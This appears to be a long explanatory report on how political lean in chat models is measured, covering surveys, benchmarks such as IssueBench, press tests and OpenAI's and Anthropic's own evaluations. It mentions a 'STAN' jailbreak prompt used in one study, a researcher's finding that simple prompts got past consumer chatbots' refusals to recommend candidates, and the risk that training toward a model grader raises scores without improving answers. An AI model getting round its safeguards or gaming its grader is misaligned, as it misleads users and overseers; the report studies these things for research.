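On issues concerning China, three of the four models were critical on balance in English and supportive on balance in Chinese. The fourth, Llama, was much less critical in Chinese than in English. Results on US issues are harder to interpret, partly because supporting an issue doesn't always mean supporting the United States. For example, one of the issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

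Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of language with the effect of the developer's country by measuring the distance between sets of answers, where 0 means identical. Language had the larger average effect, 0.066 against 0.056. The difference is modest, and only two models represent each country, so these figures are weak evidence about American or Chinese models in general. Correcting a model using tests in one language can still make its answers in another less balanced. For example, a developer who corrected GPT-4o-mini's treatment of China using only English tests could easily push its Chinese-language answers further from balance, since they already lean the other way.

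### Stable scores from unstable answers

Some prompt changes have little effect on the results. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 43 models survey questions in two styles. The plain prompt asked for a preference from a list. The other was a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, which told the model to play a character called STAN that strives to avoid norms. The team averaged each model's scores by topic and compared the two styles using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For most models, the similarity was above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

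This is real counter-evidence, because the jailbreak changes the prompt much more than swapping "opinion" for "view" does. But a similarity of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks when the numbers in both lists are positive, as they were for five of the nine topics. Suppose one style gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 on three topics and the other gives 5, 4 and 3. The two styles rank the topics in opposite order, yet the similarity is (15 + 16 + 15) / 50 = 0.92. Averaging also removes differences between questions on the same topic. Closed models, which most resist such questions, contributed fewer answers because they gave a valid response only 45% of the time, compared with 76% for open models.

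The stable and unstable findings are compatible because the studies differed in what they changed and how much they averaged. Peng and colleagues kept the question, the options and the demand for an answer the same in both styles, and added no hint of the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues deliberately added such hints. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of 62 propositions under Röttger's paraphrases but still landed in the same quarter of the chart every time, because many individual changes offset one another when averaged. A test may therefore reliably show whether a model leans left but be useless for deciding whether the lean has shrunk by a tenth.

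Chance does not explain most of the instability either. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated identical multiple-choice prompts five times, nine of the ten models contradicted themselves in fewer than 9% of cases. Repeating one prompt many times, the usual precaution, gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt but does not show how it would answer a different one.

### Voting advice through the API and with web search

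In October 2026 a test of voting advice found far stronger political leans in two models than most questionnaires do. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked the models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, using their programming interfaces (APIs) rather than the consumer apps. The prompt ended, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%.

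The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, which follows almost entirely from the other two findings. If Grok picks a Republican 92% of the time and GPT does so at most 3% of the time, they can hardly agree in more than about 11% of races.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to name anyone when Convovo asked them the same question. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this difference, saying that a developer API with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation" does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is partly fair, since most people use the apps. In the conversation that NPR described, ChatGPT offered to compare candidates by the voter's own criteria and said that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. But Parikh reported that simple prompts bypassed the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same recommendations.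 Products built on the API may not have those safeguards.

A model can also decline the direct question and still lean in the rest of the conversation, for instance when a user asks which issues matter most. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information. Of those, 76% wanted candidates' policy positions and 40% wanted help choosing, so many of these users could encounter a lean only indirectly.

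Both models searched the web before answering. GPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican, whereas Grok was more likely to look up both. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

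At TechCrunch's request, Parikh then ran 30 races with web search switched off, giving the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Leaving out refusals, it chose Democrats 96% of the time, almost exactly its rate with search. Grok made no choice in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already" in its weights, and that Grok's search terms and sources determine its result.

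This is persuasive for GPT, even with only 30 races, but it needs a qualification for Grok. Search results can favour Republicans only if the model's training or instructions lead it to search certain places and rely on what it finds there. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, which also relays TechCrunch, adds that every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, which might cover only the format of the answer or might name preferred sources. If the same hidden text was present when search was off, it did not produce Republican recommendations on its own, but it could still have guided the searches. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, did not comment by the deadline.

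Grok's 27 non-answers don't show that its weights are neutral, either, and its three choices are too few to reveal a lean. Promptfoo's agree-or-disagree test put an earlier version, Grok 4, left of centre on average. That result and Convovo's could both be right, particularly if Grok 4 answered without searching. Ordinary news questions show some sign of the same split. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) described a study by Forum AI in which biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right.

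The source of a model's political lean determines which adjustments can change it. Fine-tuning Grok on balanced essays might not change its recommendations if its searches still return the same voter guides, whereas changing its search instructions might alter the recommendations within a day. On this evidence, swapping GPT's sources would probably have little effect.

### What to hold constant in a before-and-after test

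A developer who claims to have moved a model's lean should use the same questions, word for word, before and after the adjustment. Suppose a model's score on a prompt is *L* + *w*, where *L* is its average lean over many wordings and *w* is the effect of that prompt's wording. If the prompt stays the same and the adjustment doesn't affect *w*, the difference between the two scores is the change in *L*. If the prompt changes, the difference also includes the gap between the two wordings, which averaged 0.37 for politically loaded terms on the scale from −1 to +1.

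The same reasoning applies to the language, the answer format, the model grader and anything the prompt discloses about the user. The developer also has to test through the same access route, with the same system prompt and the same rule for counting refusals. Otherwise a model that has only started declining awkward questions can appear to have lost its lean. Web search should be off in both tests, or on in both with saved results, because the web changes between tests. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025), an article about the study, reported that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits also shifted over time.

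Comparing a model before and after tuning under one set of conditions shows only that the lean moved under those conditions. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, and a developer who wants to claim more has to repeat the comparison in other settings. Suppose a model scores −0.40 when the user discloses no political views, −0.55 for a self-described liberal and −0.25 for a self-described conservative (the numbers are invented). After tuning, the scores are 0, −0.30 and +0.30. A developer who tested only the prompt without disclosure would report complete success, although the gap between the scores for liberals and conservatives has doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

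## Independent ratings of free-text answers

Chat models usually answer political questions in a few paragraphs of prose, which must then be rated for political leaning. Developers mostly use models to do the rating. Outside the companies, two research teams asked thousands of survey respondents to rate answers, and The Washington Post had one of its reporters do it. Another team labelled a sample of answers by hand and then used a model to label millions more.

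### A survey of 10,007 Americans

In spring 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models, made by eight companies, to 30 political questions on subjects such as gun control, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. American respondents then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 each. Respondents said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and in which direction, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

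*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans perceived a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. When all respondents were pooled, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the slants partisans perceived must have been small.

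The Democrats' ratings are the most informative. Psychologists have long documented a *hostile media effect*, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. This effect could explain why Republicans called the answers left-wing, but it should have led Democrats to report a right-wing slant, and they mostly reported a left-wing one too.

The size of the lean, however, depends on who is rating. In an invented example, Republicans score a model at −0.20 and Democrats score it at −0.06, with equal numbers of each in the sample. If a developer shifts the model by +0.13 and both groups notice the whole shift, the pooled average becomes 0. Neither group would call the model neutral, though, because Republicans now score it at −0.07 and Democrats at +0.07.

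Averages over topics can also hide differences between them. Fox Business reports that OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, with respondents seeing a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican one on three and none on 21. Moving every answer slightly to the right would have reduced o3's perceived slant on most topics, but it would have increased Gemini's on three and probably on many of the 21.

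In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that the researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025. Respondents now rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable slant. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. But some of the pattern may arise because people who like an answer for any reason are less likely to call it biased.

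### What happened when models were told to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested whether instructing the models to take a neutral stance would reduce the perceived slant. In one default answer on the death penalty, an Alibaba model favoured abolition because executions can't be undone, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Under the neutral instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Across the study, answers given under this instruction contained more words like "balance", "complex" and "sides", Harrison writes, and respondents found them less biased and of higher quality. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab.

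Neither account gives the size of the reduction or shows whether any answers began to look right-wing, which an average can conceal. A later study allows a rough calculation of both.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 contested issues. The prompts, ten per issue, came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered with almost no instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side of the issue and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Raters didn't know which model had written an answer or what instructions it had received.

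The team asked people how much they approved of an answer, rather than how slanted it was, and grouped them by their own position on the issue. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval on the two sides, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. A refusal may have no slant and still not be neutral by this definition, because both sides would prefer a proper answer.

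| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
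| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

(The published gaps come from unrounded scores, so one of them differs slightly from the subtraction.)

The balanced instruction closed about nine tenths of GPT-5.4's gap without going past the centre. Conservatives' approval rose by 0.08 and liberals' fell by 0.03. This is an impressive result for a single instruction, but it is an average over 20 issues. On a typical issue, the two sides' approval still differed by up to 5 points. The instruction also requires two short paragraphs, a format that would be useless to someone who wants a campaign speech or a direct answer to a factual question.

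Some participants disliked balance itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14 points lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to irritation at seeing the other side included. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare, since participants strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default ones.

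Grok's default answers had as small a gap as the balanced answers, but they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced answers. On most issues, another tested answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's gap is also small partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Liberals liked its answers on abortion and universal basic income more than conservatives did, while conservatives liked its answers on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy more than liberals did.

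Approval of the answers fell when the Reddit post was politically or emotionally charged, especially for default answers. A company that tests its neutrality tuning on calmly worded questions may therefore get better ratings than its users would give.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers and had them answer each question in 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite reported the results as percentages, which are all consistent with a set of 30 questions, so the table converts them to numbers of answers. The last column is the number of right-only answers minus the number of left-only answers, divided by 30.

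| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 (80%) | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | −0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 (70%) | 2 (7%) | 7 (23%) | −0.63 |
| Gab's Arya | 15 (50%) | 1 (3%) | 14 (47%) | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 (43%) | 0 (0%) | 17 (57%) | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 (40%) | 10 (33%) | 8 (27%) | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (7%) | 0 (0%) | 28 (93%) | −0.07 |

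Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only answers. Much of the coverage said that every model leaned left, even Grok, but for Grok that claim depends on this difference of two answers. Flipping a fair coin 22 times would produce a split at least this uneven about 83% of the time. If the reporter had judged one of the left-only answers to be right-only, the count would have been 11 each.

If the 30 questions represent a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the net lean is the square root of (*p* − *d*²)/30, where *p* is the share of one-sided answers and *d* is the net lean. For Grok this is √((0.733 − 0.004)/30), or about 0.16. Its 95% range runs from roughly −0.37 to +0.24, which includes a clear lean in either direction. GPT-5.5's range runs from about −0.94 to −0.59. Thirty questions are enough to show that GPT-5.5 leaned left under these conditions, but a developer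 could not use them to tell whether an update had moved Grok's net lean by 0.1.

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean in the table, and Mediaite called both by far the most balanced, but Grok took one side in 22 answers and Gemini did so in two. Promptfoo found the same contrast between average and spread with its agree-or-disagree statements. Someone who asked Grok a single question would probably get a partisan reply, and the party it favoured would depend on the topic. On trans rights Grok gave only a right-leaning position, which matches Elon Musk's public views. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* infers that somebody intervened on purpose, but one answer can't establish that. The tilt on this subject is probably real, whatever caused it, because conservatives in the approval study also preferred an earlier Grok on transgender athletes.

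Arya is a more direct case of tuning towards a chosen side. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built the model with "Christian values and conservative principles". Arya still fell far short of a conservative model on this measure, with fifteen answers left only and one right only. The Post had no score for the underlying model before Gab changed it, so Gab may have moved it a long way to the right or hardly at all.

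The 30-word limit probably made all the models look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use, because a model that would normally write four paragraphs, including objections, has to leave something out. Both sides can fit, though with little room to weigh the arguments. This example takes 22 words: "Supporters say the death penalty delivers justice and may deter murder. Opponents say courts convict innocent people and executions can't be undone." Gemini gave similar two-sided answers 28 times out of 30, so the limit can't account for the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5. But it does make the 80% figure a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT's users see only one side. The same caution applies to Convovo's test, which forced models to choose a candidate.

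The scoring categories would be a problem even with a generous word limit. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Gemini's answer was the only one to include an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, so it counted as the balanced one under the Post's scoring. Plenty of conservatives oppose wars of conquest, so an answer that rejects them isn't much evidence of a left lean. The Decoder objects more generally that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A developer who tuned a model to reach 100% "both" would be training it to offer some argument for every position in the question set, including those that most people on each side reject.

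Gemini's scores mostly match Google's stated aim of balanced answers. A spokesman for Anthropic told the Post that the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. That claim is harder to check against the Post's results, because a model can score well on Anthropic's even-handedness measure and still argue mainly from the left when the user takes no position. OpenAI, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond. Business Today quoted Westwood as saying that, on average, the tools don't represent nuanced policy debates neutrally.

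### IssueBench

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots on requests to write things such as essays, blog posts and raps. Its makers started with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chat models, filtered them down to about 32,000 that dealt with political matters, grouped similar ones, and picked out 212 issues, from AI regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. Graduate students turned the writing requests among the 32,000 into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank and keeping the users' spelling mistakes. Each template is filled with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which gives 2,490,576 prompts.

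The team ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models from November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. All eight have since been superseded. Two researchers labelled 500 answers on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a separate label for refusals, and disagreed on only 14. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled the rest. It often confused "wholly" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a favourable answer for a critical one, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their strength.

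With neutral wording, each model took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was favourable or critical instead of neutral. Some of these leanings are desirable, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as white supremacy. But the model also wrote very favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. It was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion.

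Part of that contrast may come from the names of the issues. "The ethics of abortion" suggests a survey of arguments, whereas "helping the homeless" strongly suggests a favourable essay. Taking the templates from real users makes the requests realistic, but it doesn't make the issue names equally neutral.

The positive and negative versions show how well a user can override the default. On 79% of issues, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote favourably when told to, and on 93% it usually wrote critically when told to. It often added points for the other side that the user hadn't requested. The more favourable its default was on an issue, the less often it produced a wholly critical text on demand (correlation −0.65). Two users who want essays on opposite sides of an issue therefore won't get equally committed ones. This suggests that a developer who wants equal help for both sides has to consider the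 default lean as well as how closely the model follows instructions.

The eight models took very similar stances. Röttger and colleagues measured the difference between the models' distributions of stances on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and even the two most different models were only 0.02 apart. The clearest exceptions were two issues about Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was much less critical than the rest. The models are so similar that a developer can't treat a competitor's model as a neutral reference point.

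The team measured partisan lean by comparing the models' stances on 20 issues with votes on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored both parties and the models from −1 to +1 on each issue by subtracting the share against it from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than either party. Democrats on the site were almost evenly split over the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

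The direction of the lean matches the surveys, but the word "extreme" could be misleading. The score for voters is based on a count of people and the score for models on a count of texts, so a model that wrote a mildly favourable essay every time would score +1, the same as a party whose voters all said yes. The scale therefore measures how consistent a model is as well as how far it leans. The twenty issues, chosen because they appeared in both datasets, are also too few to represent American politics.

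### Perceived slant and accuracy

A model's reputation can affect how people judge its answers. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe (2026) warned some participants before their conversation that the model was politically biased. They pushed back more and were less receptive than participants who got no warning. Most participants in the control group had no strong opinion about the politics of chatbots. If people form such opinions, ratings of an openly labelled Grok or ChatGPT will partly measure what they have heard about its owner. Both surveys avoided this by hiding the model's name, and later surveys would have to do the same to be comparable.

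A left–right scale also covers only part of what people disagree about. In the approval study, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were close to independent of the main divide between liberals and conservatives, so a model could take a strong position on either subject without much effect on its left–right score. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says that companies' design decisions can build in values that go beyond party politics, and she wants the companies to state those values.

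The hardest problem for these ratings is accuracy. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions about competing values, as did Stray and colleagues, who asked about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. This was sensible, because a rater's sense of fairness is about the best evidence available on questions of value. But it means the surveys can't show how raters judge a correct answer that suits one party. Hall told Harrison that an answer users find neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may seem slanted. He suspects that even a just-the-facts tone could seem biased, and his team planned to test this.

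A developer who trained a model only on perceived slant could therefore push it into false balance. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a case from February 2024 in which a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, and Gemini left the choice to the user. Google soon fixed that answer, but a rating scale that ran only from left to right would not have counted it as a fault.

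Stray and colleagues are more hopeful and expect approval from both sides to favour accurate answers, because people object when an opponent's argument misleads them. This is plausible where each side knows the other's weak points, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested it. Requiring approval from both sides wouldn't catch an error that both believe, or one that neither notices, such as a wrong polling date. Factual errors are common enough for this to matter. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

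Accuracy needs its own score, separate from slant and approval. An accurate answer about voter identification laws may annoy both camps, in which case raters would record no slant and low approval. They might give the same ratings to a careless answer that annoyed both camps by getting the facts wrong.

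## What developers report about their own tuning

Developers can test their models far more often than outside raters can. They know which version they are testing, and they can run thousands of prompts overnight, then adjust the model and measure it again the next day. They also choose the questions, the scoring rules and the results they publish, and a good score helps them sell their models. Anthropic released its political test in November 2025, four months after the federal order on "woke AI", in a setting Fortune (2025) described as one of "unusually strong political pressure".

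### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction and to be objective by default, with the user in control. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's test for this, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly slanted one from each side, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On the Mexican border, the neutral question asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

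A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. It checks for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes; amplifying the slant of the question; presenting political opinions as the model's own; covering one side of an issue that has several legitimate sides, when the user didn't ask for only one; and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its idea of objectivity, and used them to refine the instructions and check the grader's scores.

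OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models came close to the target on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions moved answers further from the target than charged conservative ones did. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, while refusals were rare.

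Testing five slants checks consistency across wordings better than a questionnaire with one version of each item. The asymmetry also suggests that the models were readier to go along with an angry liberal than with an angry conservative. But the overall score doesn't show the direction of bias. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a model that moves from −0.20 to −0.14 and one that moves from −0.20 to +0.14 both end up 30% closer to neutral. A score that only measures the amount of bias would rate the two changes equally, even though the second model now leans right.

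OpenAI's test leaves out web search because search depends on separate systems for finding and selecting sources. That is a reasonable way to study the model itself, but many people use ChatGPT with search on. In Convovo's voting-advice test, Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared when the researchers switched search off, so a model that scores as unbiased without search may still give biased answers with it. OpenAI also began with American English, though it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

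### What a 30% reduction means

The baseline for the 30% matters because the two older models have different scores. A score 30% below o3's would be 0.097, only about a tenth better than GPT-4o's, while a score 30% below GPT-4o's would be 0.075.

The zero point matters more because, as OpenAI notes, even its reference answers do not score 0 under its strict rubric. If the best answers its staff could write are still penalized, every model's score includes a floor that tuning can't be expected to remove. The table shows what a 30% cut from GPT-4o's score would mean with different floors.

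| Reference answers' score (invented) | GPT-4o's distance above it | Distance after a 30% cut | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.075 | 30% |
| 0.03 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 42% |
| 0.06 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 68% |

If the reference answers set a higher floor for the score, the same reduction is more impressive because the model has closed more of the possible gap. Further progress is also harder to interpret. A model that scored below the reference answers would have learned to satisfy the grader's criteria better than OpenAI's own examples of objectivity do. This could happen because OpenAI built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. If training rewards whatever the grader rewards, the score can improve faster than the answers users read.

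OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. If, hypothetically, 1% of answers dealt with politics, a rate of 0.01% overall would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT slants its answers on a topic such as immigration.

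### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tunes Claude through character training and the system prompt. Besides the trait about not being identifiable as conservative or liberal, Anthropic has published several others used in training. One has Claude respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". This looks like a correction for a left lean, since the wording suggests that Claude needs a reminder to respect the traditional side. Another has Claude avoid rhetoric that could serve as political advertising or propaganda. In the system prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited opinions. Claude should also describe each side's views in words that side would accept, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test.

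The company's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One pair asks the model to explain why some people consider the Republican approach to healthcare better, then why some consider the Democratic approach better. Other tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and requests for an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

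The next table combines Anthropic's results from November 2025 with a few figures that Anthropic published later that month in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 19% | 3% | No |
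| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | 1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 17% | 4% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. It also warns that repeating the test could move the scores somewhat beyond their stated margins of error. In its original post, Anthropic reported a score of 28% for Sonnet 4.5 on opposing views, then corrected it to 35% eleven days later.

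Differences in system prompts, shown in the last column, weaken the comparison between companies. Claude had a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic used the prompts that were publicly available and acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably affect the score. GPT-5 scored five points below Sonnet 4.5, but that gap might shrink or disappear if both ran with their usual prompts, or with none. The models also differed in how much reasoning they did before answering. Gemini's result is more impressive because it had no system prompt. Llama did have one, so the lack of a prompt can't explain its result.

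Anthropic lists other limits of the test. It focuses on American politics, evaluates single replies to short prompts, and weights all pairs equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic. A model that failed every pair on abortion and passed everything else would lose less than one point, because abortion is one of 150 topics, or 0.7% of the test.

### Models as graders

Both companies used their own models as graders, and both graders were among the models being tested. This risks favouritism, and a grader may also overlook the same things as the model it grades. OpenAI's grader must decide whether an issue has "multiple, legitimate viewpoints" before it can penalise an answer for covering only one. If training has taught both models to treat some conservative position as fringe, the grader won't penalise the other model for omitting it.

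In Anthropic's results, a Claude model ranked Gemini and Grok above itself, which does not suggest crude favouritism. When Anthropic compared graders, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

Chance could account for much of the 92% agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Averaged over the six models, about 90% of pairs passed. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would both pass 81% of pairs and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. On that assumption, the agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was a bit more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

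Model graders from two companies could easily share a political lean, so their agreement isn't equivalent to agreement between independent judges. In *IssueBench*, eight models from different developers took almost the same stances on 212 issues. Disagreement between human graders may also be informative. If liberals and conservatives disagree about whether two essays are equally persuasive, more consistent verdicts from two models don't settle the question.

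When Claude and GPT-5 graded responses to a subsample of 250 prompts for even-handedness, Anthropic found that their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some, one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. In others, both sides got help but one got better arguments and evidence. Claude's grading fits Anthropic's definition better, but Llama 4's 66% score depends on how strictly the grader applies that definition.

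The two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across the six models. One model scored far below the rest, so the correlation mostly reflects how the graders scored that model and is weak evidence that they agreed on the order of the other five.

Still, comparing two essays is probably easier for a model than placing one answer on a left–right scale. A grader can tell which essay has more evidence without knowing where the political centre lies. Paired prompts therefore avoid much of the difficulty Promptfoo had with its graders, whose average ratings differed by more than the gap between two of the models they rated.

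### Claude's scores from version to version

Anthropic repeats its paired-prompt test for new models, so its system cards come closest to a series of measurements of one developer's tuning. It reported on Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5 in June. The later figures come from its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking.

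| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Yes | Highest so far, but within the margin of error of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Similar to Opus 4.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Yes | Comparable to Opus 4.7 | More often than Opus 4.7 | Fewest of three models |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Yes | Within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7%, fewest of three models |
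| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Both ways | Better than Opus 4.8, mainly without the prompt | 75.8%, against 59.5% for Opus 4.8 (with the prompt) | Fewer than Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (Sept 2026) | No | 98.3%, against 94.9% for Mythos 5 | | 2.1%, against 5.1% for Mythos 5 |
| Fable 5.1 (Sept 2026) | Yes | Comparable to Opus 5 and Fable 5 | Most often of recent Claude models | Similar to earlier models |

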